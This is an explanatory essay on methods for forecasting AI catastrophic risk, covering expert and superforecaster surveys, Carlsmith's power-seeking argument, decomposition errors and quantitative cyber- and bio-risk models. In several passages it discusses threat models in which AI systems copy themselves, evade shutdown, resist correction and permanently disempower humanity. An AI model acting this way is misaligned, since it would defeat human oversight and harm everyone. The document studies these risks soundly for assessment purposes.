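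The table compares this indicator with two others for the same forecaster.

| Indicator | Chance it appears | Risk if it appears | Risk if it doesn't | Expected change | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warning sign above | 20% | 15% | 2.5% | 4.0 points | 10% |
| Dramatic but unlikely | 1% | 60% | 4.4% | 1.1 points | 6% |
| Likely but weak | 60% | 6% | 3.5% | 1.2 points | 0.8% |

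The first indicator scores highest on both measures. The weak indicator scores slightly higher than the dramatic one in percentage points but removes much less uncertainty, so the choice of measure can reverse a ranking.

An indicator can change two people's estimates without bringing them closer together. If one person's estimate goes from 1% to 2% and another's from 20% to 40%, their disagreement has doubled. The institute therefore uses a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is how much two people can expect their disagreement to shrink. It is highest when they disagree only about whether the indicator will appear. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They will almost agree by 2031, whether or not that growth occurs.

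### Worried and unworried forecasters look for cruxes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's follow-up to the XPT. This was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds, and it ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given extinction by AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

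The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median initial forecast was 0.1% among sceptics and 25% among worried participants.

Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. They and the organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, the questions whose answers would most change a forecast or narrow a disagreement. The organisers turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and gave four a more careful treatment of about an hour each.

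The table shows some of the results. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't average out exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
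| The median XPT superforecaster gives extinction by AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Countries enforce an AI research pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% / 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.1% |

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics these people were superforecasters, and for worried participants they were alignment researchers such as Paul Christiano. This could be deference, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. If so, these questions are poor early indicators, because they depend on other people noticing the danger first.

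Some popular topics had very little effect on the estimates. The median participant in each group wouldn't have changed their estimate if US growth averaged 4% a year or if the government required testing of AI systems before release. The organisers also asked whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030, which the worried group gave a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. A "yes" would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.10% to 0.12% and slightly lowered the worried group's.

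The best crux for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find the dangerous abilities in the table's first row. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant. Rosenberg and colleagues use a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael, as an example.

Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found the abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so the gap would widen to 30.3 points. If they didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would barely move, leaving 19.2 points. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 22.2%, so the expected gap is

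0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

The best crux would thus close about one point. (The researchers report a gap of 21.48 points, 5.35% smaller than before, because they take the percentage from a logarithmic measure of disagreement and apply it to the original gap.)

Even that one-point reduction in the gap depends on using a compromise probability for the crux. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points. With Yael's 31.5%, it stays at 22.7, because Yael can't consistently make a forecast and expect to lower it later. Blake expects events to lower Yael's forecast by almost two points, while Yael expects hardly any change in either forecast.

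The disagreement would shrink mainly if the abilities do not appear, because the worried group would then become slightly less worried. The sceptics would become ten times as worried if evaluators found the abilities, but they considered this very unlikely. The answers to other questions would widen the disagreement. If the named alignment researchers fail to halve their estimates by 2030, which both groups thought more likely than not, the worried group would become more worried and the median sceptic would not change their estimate.

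These figures are rough. The worried group put the chance of the evaluators' finding at 40% in the ten-minute version of the question and 25% in the longer version, which was worded slightly differently. The organisers also did not find out how people would respond to several events together. Ten cruxes might close much more of the gap than one, but their effects wouldn't simply add up, because many of them would tend to happen together.

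### What the two groups still disagreed about

By the end, the sceptics' median forecast was 0.12% and the worried participants' was 20%. Six worried participants had lowered their forecasts and none had raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to take an interest, so those three changes owed little to the sceptics' arguments.

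Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the rest of the disagreement, since in follow-up surveys each side could summarise the other's case much as the other side would have. The disagreement also wasn't mainly about whether a few people would survive in remote places. The worried group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave it 1%.

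Both groups expected very capable AI by 2100, but they disagreed about when it would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Because much of the disagreement is about what happens centuries from now, events before 2030 can do little to settle it.

The underlying disagreement was about where to start. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out others. One commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project suggested that the worried side relies on long arguments because it is predicting a break with history and so has to explain why history is a bad guide. Another agreed but replied that long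 arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument is probably wrong if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. That reply would be stronger if those records included questions of this kind.

### Conditional trees

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for better indicators by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. In an interview of about an hour, each person gave a probability of human extinction by AI by 2100, then usually described a path of increasingly strong warning signs and said how each would change that probability. The result is a conditional tree, in which every event multiplies the risk by some factor. In the paper's illustration, vaccination halves a person's chance of infection and a known exposure then multiplies it by 3.5, so a 10% chance would fall to 5% and then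 rise to 17.5%.

A tree also helps people find where they disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that a critic can keep the structure of another person's tree, put in their own probabilities and see the result.

The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their forecast of extinction. For comparison, they did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions in this comparison were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (*p* = 0.025).

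The factor of nine is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody had selected the ten popular questions as signs of extinction. People choose such questions because the events are interesting in themselves. The best of the ten reduced the superforecasters' uncertainty by only 0.28%. The best interview question reduced it by 6.34%, but that question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. Such an indicator is informative because it is so close to the disaster, which also makes it a late warning.

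The second-ranked question, at 3.55%, would resolve by 2030. It covers harm short of death, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or preventing at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The superforecasters tended to favour concrete harms like these, whereas the experts also put a lot of weight on whether researchers had aligned advanced AI. The exact ranking is not very reliable, because there were only eight raters and they made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put four of the most informative questions to the public, each paired with the question about extinction.

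### A test case in biology

Conditional forecasts about biological weapons can already be compared with some real results. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, then revised it under 13 scenarios about what large language models (LLMs) could do.

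| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Major economies would also require firms that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

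Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%. Taken at face value, this meant the risk was now 1.5% under the experts' conditional forecast, five times their baseline.

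A later experiment gave reasons for doubt. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use LLMs from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports median forecasts from 77 people that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would finish the three core tasks. In fact, 6.6% of the internet group (about five people) and 5.2% of the LLM group (about four) finished them.

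Counts this small can't rule out a useful effect. The trial's report, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, estimates that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that access to LLMs made novices about four times as accurate on biology problems solved at a computer. Knowing how to fix an experiment on paper is evidently different from getting it to work in a laboratory. The experts who said 1.5% may have expected a model that passed the virology test to be more useful in a laboratory than the models of 2025 were.

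The 77 forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, using a slightly broader definition that included $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3% before they learned the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards, among the 65 who answered again. They made the first forecast after o3 had passed the virology threshold, yet they were no more worried than the earlier panel had been before o3 passed it. Only a few of them may have belonged to that panel, so this doesn't prove that anyone failed to change their forecast as they had said they would. But it suggests that people may not react to an event the way they predicted when it was hypothetical.

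Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what risk they would estimate if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of the LLM group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. If someone runs that trial and gets similar results, researchers can also test whether the same forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would.

### Conditional forecasts don't measure causes

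An indicator can be useful without causing the outcome it predicts. A barometer falls before a storm, but holding up its needle would not prevent the storm. McCaslin and her colleagues therefore let interviewees choose events that were only signs of danger. A planner deciding on a policy, however, needs to know what the policy would change, and an ordinary conditional forecast can be badly misleading about that.

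Karger and colleagues use mask mandates to illustrate a problem with conditional forecasts. Forecasters could estimate American deaths from COVID if the government requires masks and if it doesn't, but the difference between the two estimates wouldn't be the effect of the mandate, because governments are more likely to require masks when an outbreak is bad.

Suppose an outbreak is equally likely to be severe or mild. Without a mandate, it will kill 400,000 people if severe and 100,000 if mild, and a mandate would cut either figure by a quarter. The government has an 80% chance of introducing one in a severe outbreak and a 20% chance in a mild one. News of a mandate therefore means an 80% chance that the outbreak is severe, and expected deaths are

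0.8 × 300,000 + 0.2 × 75,000 = 255,000.

News that there won't be one means only a 20% chance of a severe outbreak, and expected deaths are

0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 = 160,000.

Both forecasts are correct. A reader who mistook the difference between the forecasts for the effect of masks would conclude that masks kill 95,000 people, when in this example a mandate saves 62,500 lives on average.

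The remedy is to specify how the policy comes about. Karger and colleagues would ask for expected deaths if the government introduced the mask mandate immediately, with everything else the same, and for a baseline without it. An immediate mandate leaves no time for the outbreak to get worse first. If forecasters in March 2020 had considered a mandate starting in March 2021, they would have had to imagine every state the pandemic might have reached by then. An ordinary forecast of deaths already includes some chance that the government will require masks later, so the cleanest baseline is a world in which it doesn't introduce the mandate now.

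Most of the forecasts about AI lack this protection. Participants in the adversarial collaboration gave their risk estimates "conditional on this question resolving positively", and Rosenberg and colleagues believe most of them considered everything the event would reveal about the world. One worried participant would have lowered their estimate after a year of 15% economic growth, reasoning that humanity would have survived the arrival of very powerful AI. Strict regulation could instead raise estimates, because governments might pass it only after something alarming had happened.

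The worried group put the risk at 9% after a six-month pause and 21.8% without one. The difference doesn't measure the effect of the pause alone, because a world whose governments can agree on a pause and enforce it is probably better at handling AI in other ways. LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress and AIRO's conditional forecasts need the same caution. The biorisk study is better evidence of a policy's effect because it held the models' abilities fixed while varying the safeguards, though countries that adopt such safeguards might also be better prepared for epidemics in general.

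A causal version of the pause question might be:

> Suppose that tomorrow a government-enforced order stops every major AI company from training more capable models for six months, and that no new evidence of danger prompted the order. What is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100? What is the probability if there is no such order tomorrow and everything else is the same?

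Forecasters would find this scenario harder to imagine than the one in an ordinary conditional question, because governments rarely act without a reason. The question also can't fully resolve, because at most one of the two worlds will exist. Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring for their COVID policy forecasts for this reason. Using it to score forecasts of a pause's effects would leave them vulnerable to mistakes that forecasters share.

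## Models that break the risk into steps

A conditional forecast links two events. Forecasters can also string several together into a chain that runs from the present to the disaster, and multiply the links to get a probability for the whole path. With three events, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Every probability after the first assumes that all the earlier events have happened. Forecasters call this method decomposition. They hope that people can judge each step better than they can judge the total risk of extinction, and that two people who disagree about the total can find which step they disagree on.

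Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also multiplies their errors. Five steps at 70% each give 17%, and five at 80% give 33%, so a forecaster who is ten points too low at every step ends up with about half the correct probability. With ten steps, the figures are 2.8% and 10.7%. Superforecasters can distinguish 70% from 80% on questions about the coming months, but there is little evidence that anyone can do so on questions about the 2060s.

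### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith set out the best-known chain of steps for AI risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he worked at Open Philanthropy. He asked whether, by 2070, humans will have lost control of AI systems that then permanently take power from humanity. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

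| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
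| 5. Their power grows until they permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave premise 3 only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many faulty systems before release, and regulation and the threat of lawsuits to discourage companies from releasing doubtful ones. He gave premise 4 a higher probability because he expected the less responsible developers to go ahead and the others to feel pressure to follow. He returned to 40% for premise 5. The disempowerment of everybody would be far worse than a trillion dollars of damage, which is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas.

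In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. He didn't update the probabilities of the individual premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about. Setting the first two premises to 100% raises the 2021 total only to 9.9%, so news of faster AI progress would hardly have been enough to explain the increase. This suggests that he had also become more worried about a later step.

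The original estimate was also uncertain. When Carlsmith gave the premises low and high probabilities, the overall risk ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also warned that he mostly discusses these questions with friends and colleagues who tend to be worried about AI already.

The estimates for each premise may be more useful than the total. A reader who thinks premise 3 has a probability of 10% can substitute that figure, get a total of 1.3%, and see exactly where they disagree with Carlsmith. Researchers can also gather evidence on each premise separately, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) does with a closely related set of claims.

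### The multiple-stage fallacy

A person can make almost any event seem unlikely by splitting it into enough stages and giving each a reasonable-looking probability. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith discusses three ways it might happen.

People may treat the steps as more independent than they are, because it is hard to imagine fully believing all the earlier premises. Suppose a disaster needs five steps, and their chances depend only on whether AI is hard to control. Each step has an 80% chance if it is and a 20% chance if it isn't. A forecaster who thinks the two cases are equally likely will give any one step 50%, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. But the right answer is the average of 0.8⁵ and 0.2⁵, which is 16%. Each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, so the conditional probabilities should climb from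 50% to 68%, 76%, 79% and finally 80%.

People may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Ten steps at 99% each multiply to about 90%, but someone who is uncomfortable going above 90% on any step will get at most about 35%. Dividing the same argument into more steps will lower that person's estimate of the risk further.

Finally, the disaster may happen by another route, such as somebody building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2. Carlsmith therefore accepts that his total is a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070, and says he would add perhaps a percentage point or two. He leaves out people who use AI to seize power for themselves, which would need a separate chain of premises.

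His defence is that some events require many things to go wrong, and that a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly may forget some of them. A bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is weak support, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

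Decomposition can exaggerate a risk just as easily. Suppose humanity will be safe only if five things go right, each with an 80% chance. The chance of safety is then 33%, and the chance of disaster is 67%. If instead the disaster needs five things to go wrong, each with the same 80% chance, its probability is 33%. Much of the disagreement about AI is over which of these models is closer to the truth, and multiplying probabilities can't settle that. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration distrusted arguments with many steps because any step might fail. Yudkowsky warned of the opposite error, and forecasters who consider only one of these concerns will err in a predictable direction.

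The objection is a good reason to treat Carlsmith's 5% as a minimum, given his own assumptions, and to ask whether a forecaster's later conditional probabilities are high enough, but it doesn't justify any particular higher number. Carlsmith seems to have taken the earlier premises into account to some extent, since he says he raised his probability for premise 4 a lot because he was assuming that premises 2 and 3 were true.

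### Why the average can be far above the typical case

A forecaster who can't decide whether a step deserves 10% or 90% could give it a range, then have a computer draw values from the steps' ranges many times. Froolow did this with Carlsmith's chain in *Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, and argued that the typical result was much lower than the average, so people are more likely to live in a low-risk world than in a high-risk one.

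For example, suppose a disaster needs four steps. Each step has either a 90% or a 10% chance of happening, and the forecaster considers the two values equally likely.

| Steps that stand at 90% | Chance of being in this world | Risk in this world | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25% | 65.6% | 4.10 points |
| 3 | 25% | 7.3% | 1.82 points |
| 2 | 37.5% | 0.81% | 0.30 points |
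| 1 | 25% | 0.09% | 0.02 points |
| 0 | 6.25% | 0.01% | less than 0.01 points |

The median risk is 0.81%, and more than two-thirds of the worlds have a risk below 1%. The mean is 6.25%, and about two-thirds of it comes from the worst world. The geometric mean of the odds gives a risk of 0.88%, close to the median.

The mean is the right figure for a forecaster who has to act now, just as it is for a planner who finds several experts' theories equally likely. Multiplying four probabilities of 50% gives the same number. Uncertainty about the steps has lowered the median but not the probability of disaster.

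The essay's name and method come from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of aliens. The average number of civilisations is misleading there because it doesn't give the chance that there are any. If the galaxy is equally likely to contain a million other civilisations or none, the average is 500,000, yet there is a 50% chance that humans are alone. A model of AI risk instead averages probabilities, and their mean is itself the probability that people want to know.

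Critics of the essay made this point and also objected to drawing a separate value for each step. If the four steps above are either all at 90% or all at 10%, the mean rises from 6.25% to 33%, although each step still averages 50%. That seems closer to how people disagree about AI, because someone who thinks AI will be hard to control usually also thinks its failures will be hard to contain.

The spread of results does matter for research, because it shows how much further study could change the estimate, which a single probability can't show. If the steps are independent and a study finds that one of them has a probability of 10%, the overall risk falls from 6.25% to 1.25%. If the study finds 90%, the risk rises to 11.25%.

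### What nuclear engineers do

Engineers have been multiplying failure probabilities for decades, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the nuclear and aerospace industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault-tree and event-tree diagrams.

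A fault tree starts from the disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backwards to the failures that could produce it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough, and two independent failures with probabilities *p* and *q* combine to *p* + *q* − *pq*. An event tree works forwards from an event such as a loss of cooling water, and branches each time a safety system or an operator succeeds or fails.

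Treating Carlsmith's premises as independent is the same mistake as ignoring a shared power supply when estimating the chance that a reactor's two backup pumps both fail. If each pump fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But if they share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 900. Overlooking the shared supply, which engineers call a common cause, would understate that chance by a factor of about 11.

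Regulators can use numbers like these to set limits. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the American rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. For one aircraft in constant use, that is less than once in about 114,000 years.

Breaking risk into steps suits reactors and aircraft because engineers can list most of the ways they fail and can test the parts. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose AI system that millions of people use for different things. An AI system might also resist attempts to correct it, whereas nuclear contamination, as Carlsmith points out, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid the clean-up crew. The system might even look for combinations of failures that its designers missed. Some researchers have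 responded by asking assessors to record their assumptions and to give broad bands of probability and severity instead of exact figures. Bands better reflect what assessors know, but they are harder to multiply.

### A ransomware attack in numbers

Murray and colleagues, who mostly work at the research organisation SaferAI, have adapted the engineers' approach into a six-step method. Modellers choose a scenario, break it into quantities they can estimate, and work out the value of each, assuming attackers get no real help from AI. They then choose tests of AI ability relevant to those quantities, ask experts how much an AI system with given test results would change the quantities, and combine the estimates in a simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

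In one of the nine, a criminal gang of about ten people attacks a firm with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in software that faces the internet, copies the firm's data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom, hoping for around $100,000. The model estimates the expected damage per year as

gangs × attempts per gang × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues started with roughly 700 groups that carry out attacks using ransomware from larger criminal operators. They assumed that about 200 were gangs of the right size and that 40% of those went after firms like this one, which leaves 80. They then assumed that 40% of the 80 both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs. With more extreme but still plausible assumptions, the number could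 be as low as one or as high as 40. Each gang most likely makes 200 attempts a year, with a range from 75 to 500.

Multiplying the most likely values gives 2,000 attempts a year. This is too low as an average, because both ranges stretch further upwards than downwards. The model uses a curve whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6.

For simplicity, if we treat the ranges above as the curve's end points, the means are 13.5 gangs and 229 attempts per gang, or about 3,100 attacks a year. Experts tend to report the value they find most likely, so multiplying those values would underestimate the total.

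The modellers estimate an attack's chance of success by breaking it into successive steps. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods that divides attacks into 14 tactics, such as gaining entry, moving through the network and getting data out. They keep only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack, and estimate the chance that each succeeds if the one before it did.

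Modellers then need evidence about AI. The study used two sets of tests: 40 hacking puzzles from competitions and 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Modellers rank the tasks by difficulty and ask experts to imagine an AI system that can reliably do every task up to a certain level. The experts then estimate how many gangs there would be and how often each step would succeed. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They answered in two rounds under the IDEA protocol. Each had to give 50 best guesses, one for each of ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, along with ranges and reasons.

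Some answers show how hard this was. One expert's figure for the scenario with AI help was only a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

The effect of several modest changes can be large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of attempts succeed and each success does $500,000 of damage. The baseline is then

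10 × 200 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $50 million a year.

Now suppose AI draws in half as many gangs again, lets each make 20% more attempts, raises the success rate to 8% and adds 10% to the damage. The total becomes

15 × 240 × 0.08 × $550,000 ≈ $158 million.

None of the four changes is dramatic, but together they more than triple the damage.

The modellers use a Bayesian network to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the total. Each node in the network is a quantity, and arrows show which quantities depend on which. On each run of the simulation, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run preserves the links between that person's answers. For example, if one expert gives two steps 90% each and another gives them 10% each, multiplying each expert's figures and then averaging the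 results gives 41%, while averaging the experts first gives 50% × 50%, or 25%.

The results suggested that the best AI systems of autumn 2025 had already raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Human experts estimated uplift only for the ransomware attack on smaller firms, and language models playing the part of experts supplied the rest. Both groups assessed the ransomware scenario, and the humans expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human results were so skewed that the mean lay above the range containing the middle half of them. In the four-step table, the mean is well above the median but still inside the corresponding range.

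In the espionage scenario, the estimated risk unexpectedly fell with the AI of 2025. The language models' stated reason was that AI tools might hinder elite hackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if nothing in the world has changed. Murray and colleagues report this and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

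### What the modellers have not solved

Ransomware suits this kind of model because criminals attack firms every day and victims can measure their losses in dollars. For their 2026 paper, Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts to discuss the obstacles to building good models of catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

One of the problems was that steps can depend on each other, and the experts did not agree on how to handle this. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be linked, and a model with ten quantities has 45. Estimating all those links takes a lot of work, so most models assume there are none. Yet an AI system that is good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at helping that software avoid detection. A more detailed model can represent such links, but it needs more estimates, and when the data are poor, the extra estimates may add more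 error than they remove.

Most models also describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, but in practice defenders install updates and attackers change their methods, sometimes within hours. The ransomware model leaves out new defences, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Even if that is right for a year or two, it would be risky to assume it for 2050.

Modellers may also lose a baseline they need, the rate at which attacks would succeed without AI. Once most attackers use AI, new data will no longer show that rate.

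For existential risk, the most serious weakness of these models is incomplete coverage. A set of scenarios includes only what somebody thought of, so many of the experts' models give only lower bounds. Statisticians can add a "leak" term for all the routes that a model omits, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. That may be acceptable for ransomware, but a model of extinction could miss most of the risk this way. If it included one route with a probability of 0.1%, and all the unmodelled routes added up to 1%, more than 90% of the risk would be in the leak. Further work on the modelled route would then barely improve the estimate of the total risk. Cybersecurity has its catalogue of tactics, but according to Jackson and colleagues, nothing equivalent exists for biological weapons or loss of control.

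A view emerged at the workshop that researchers should build several models instead of looking for the best one. If models with different structures give similar answers, researchers should be more confident in those answers, and if the answers differ, comparing the models shows which assumptions matter. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most. Weather forecasters combine models in this way with good results, but they can weight each model by its past accuracy, which AI modellers can't yet do. Models may also give similar answers only because the people who built them share the same assumptions.

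### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation can be free of arithmetical mistakes and still rest on a false assumption. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg worked out what this means for very small probabilities, such as the chance that a particle collider destroys the Earth. The full probability has two parts:

P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

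Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it is. The total is

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or one in a million. That is a thousand times the argument's own figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Refining the argument until it gives one in a trillion would make no noticeable difference. Having other people look for mistakes would do more good, since halving the chance of a flaw would halve the total.

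The weak point is the last number, the probability of disaster if the argument is wrong. An argument's failure doesn't make the disaster likely, and if the risk would still be one in a billion without the argument, the correction is negligible. Forecasters have to get this probability from outside the argument, perhaps from a reference class. Otherwise anyone could assign a one-in-a-million risk to a wild story by pointing out that its critics might be mistaken.

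A sceptic may argue that the ten-year risk from AI is 0.1%. If the argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 5%, the sceptic's overall estimate should be 0.59%, nearly six times as high, unless the 0.1% already allows for that chance. Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1% could move either way. With a 30% chance that his model is wrong, it would fall to 3.6% if the risk is then 0.1%, and rise to 9.6% if the risk is then 20%. Doubts about the model change very low estimates most, because they can rise a lot but can hardly fall.

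This is also why the aviation rule deserves more trust than a similar figure for AI. Engineers can't establish a rate of one in a billion by calculation alone, but airlines fly so many hours that a serious error in the model would soon show up in the accident records.

### Checking the parts

Researchers can test some of the inputs to a probability of extinction, even though they can't test the probability itself against outcomes. The simplest test is whether reviewers notice bad inputs. Murray and colleagues secretly replaced three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, with false ones, then sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert to review. He objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, his field has plenty of data, and he would miss errors that his whole profession shares.

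Modellers can also change each input and see how much the total changes. If doubling an input barely affects the total, they don't need to refine it. The test is less useful for a single chain of steps, because doubling the probability of any step doubles the total. It is more useful when there are alternative routes to the same outcome, since making an unlikely route slightly easier may not change the total much. A model whose total changes little is less vulnerable to bad inputs, but its structure could still be wrong.

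Experiments can test individual steps in a model. In the laboratory trial on virus reconstruction, AI helped novices far less than forecasters had expected, so anyone who used a figure similar to the forecast in a model of biological risk has a reason to revisit it. Murray and colleagues want to publish their predictions before such trials begin, which would prevent modellers from explaining away a contradictory result afterwards. Trials can only test existing AI systems, and they can't test some steps, such as how much AI would help a national intelligence agency attack a government.

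The models can also be checked against data on real attacks. One of the SaferAI models predicts that gangs will carry out many more attacks that combine theft with encryption once AI can complete all the tasks based on real software flaws. Security firms should be able to detect an increase that large. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly damage stays the same, something in the model is wrong, but the error may be hard to identify because AI and the defences against it are both changing so quickly.

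Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of each model's assumptions, with the evidence for each, and revising the model when a new AI system or a new type of attack undermines them. This would suit Carlsmith's chain of premises well, because the first four concern things people could observe. Researchers can already study how often AI systems seek power in tests and whether developers catch it.

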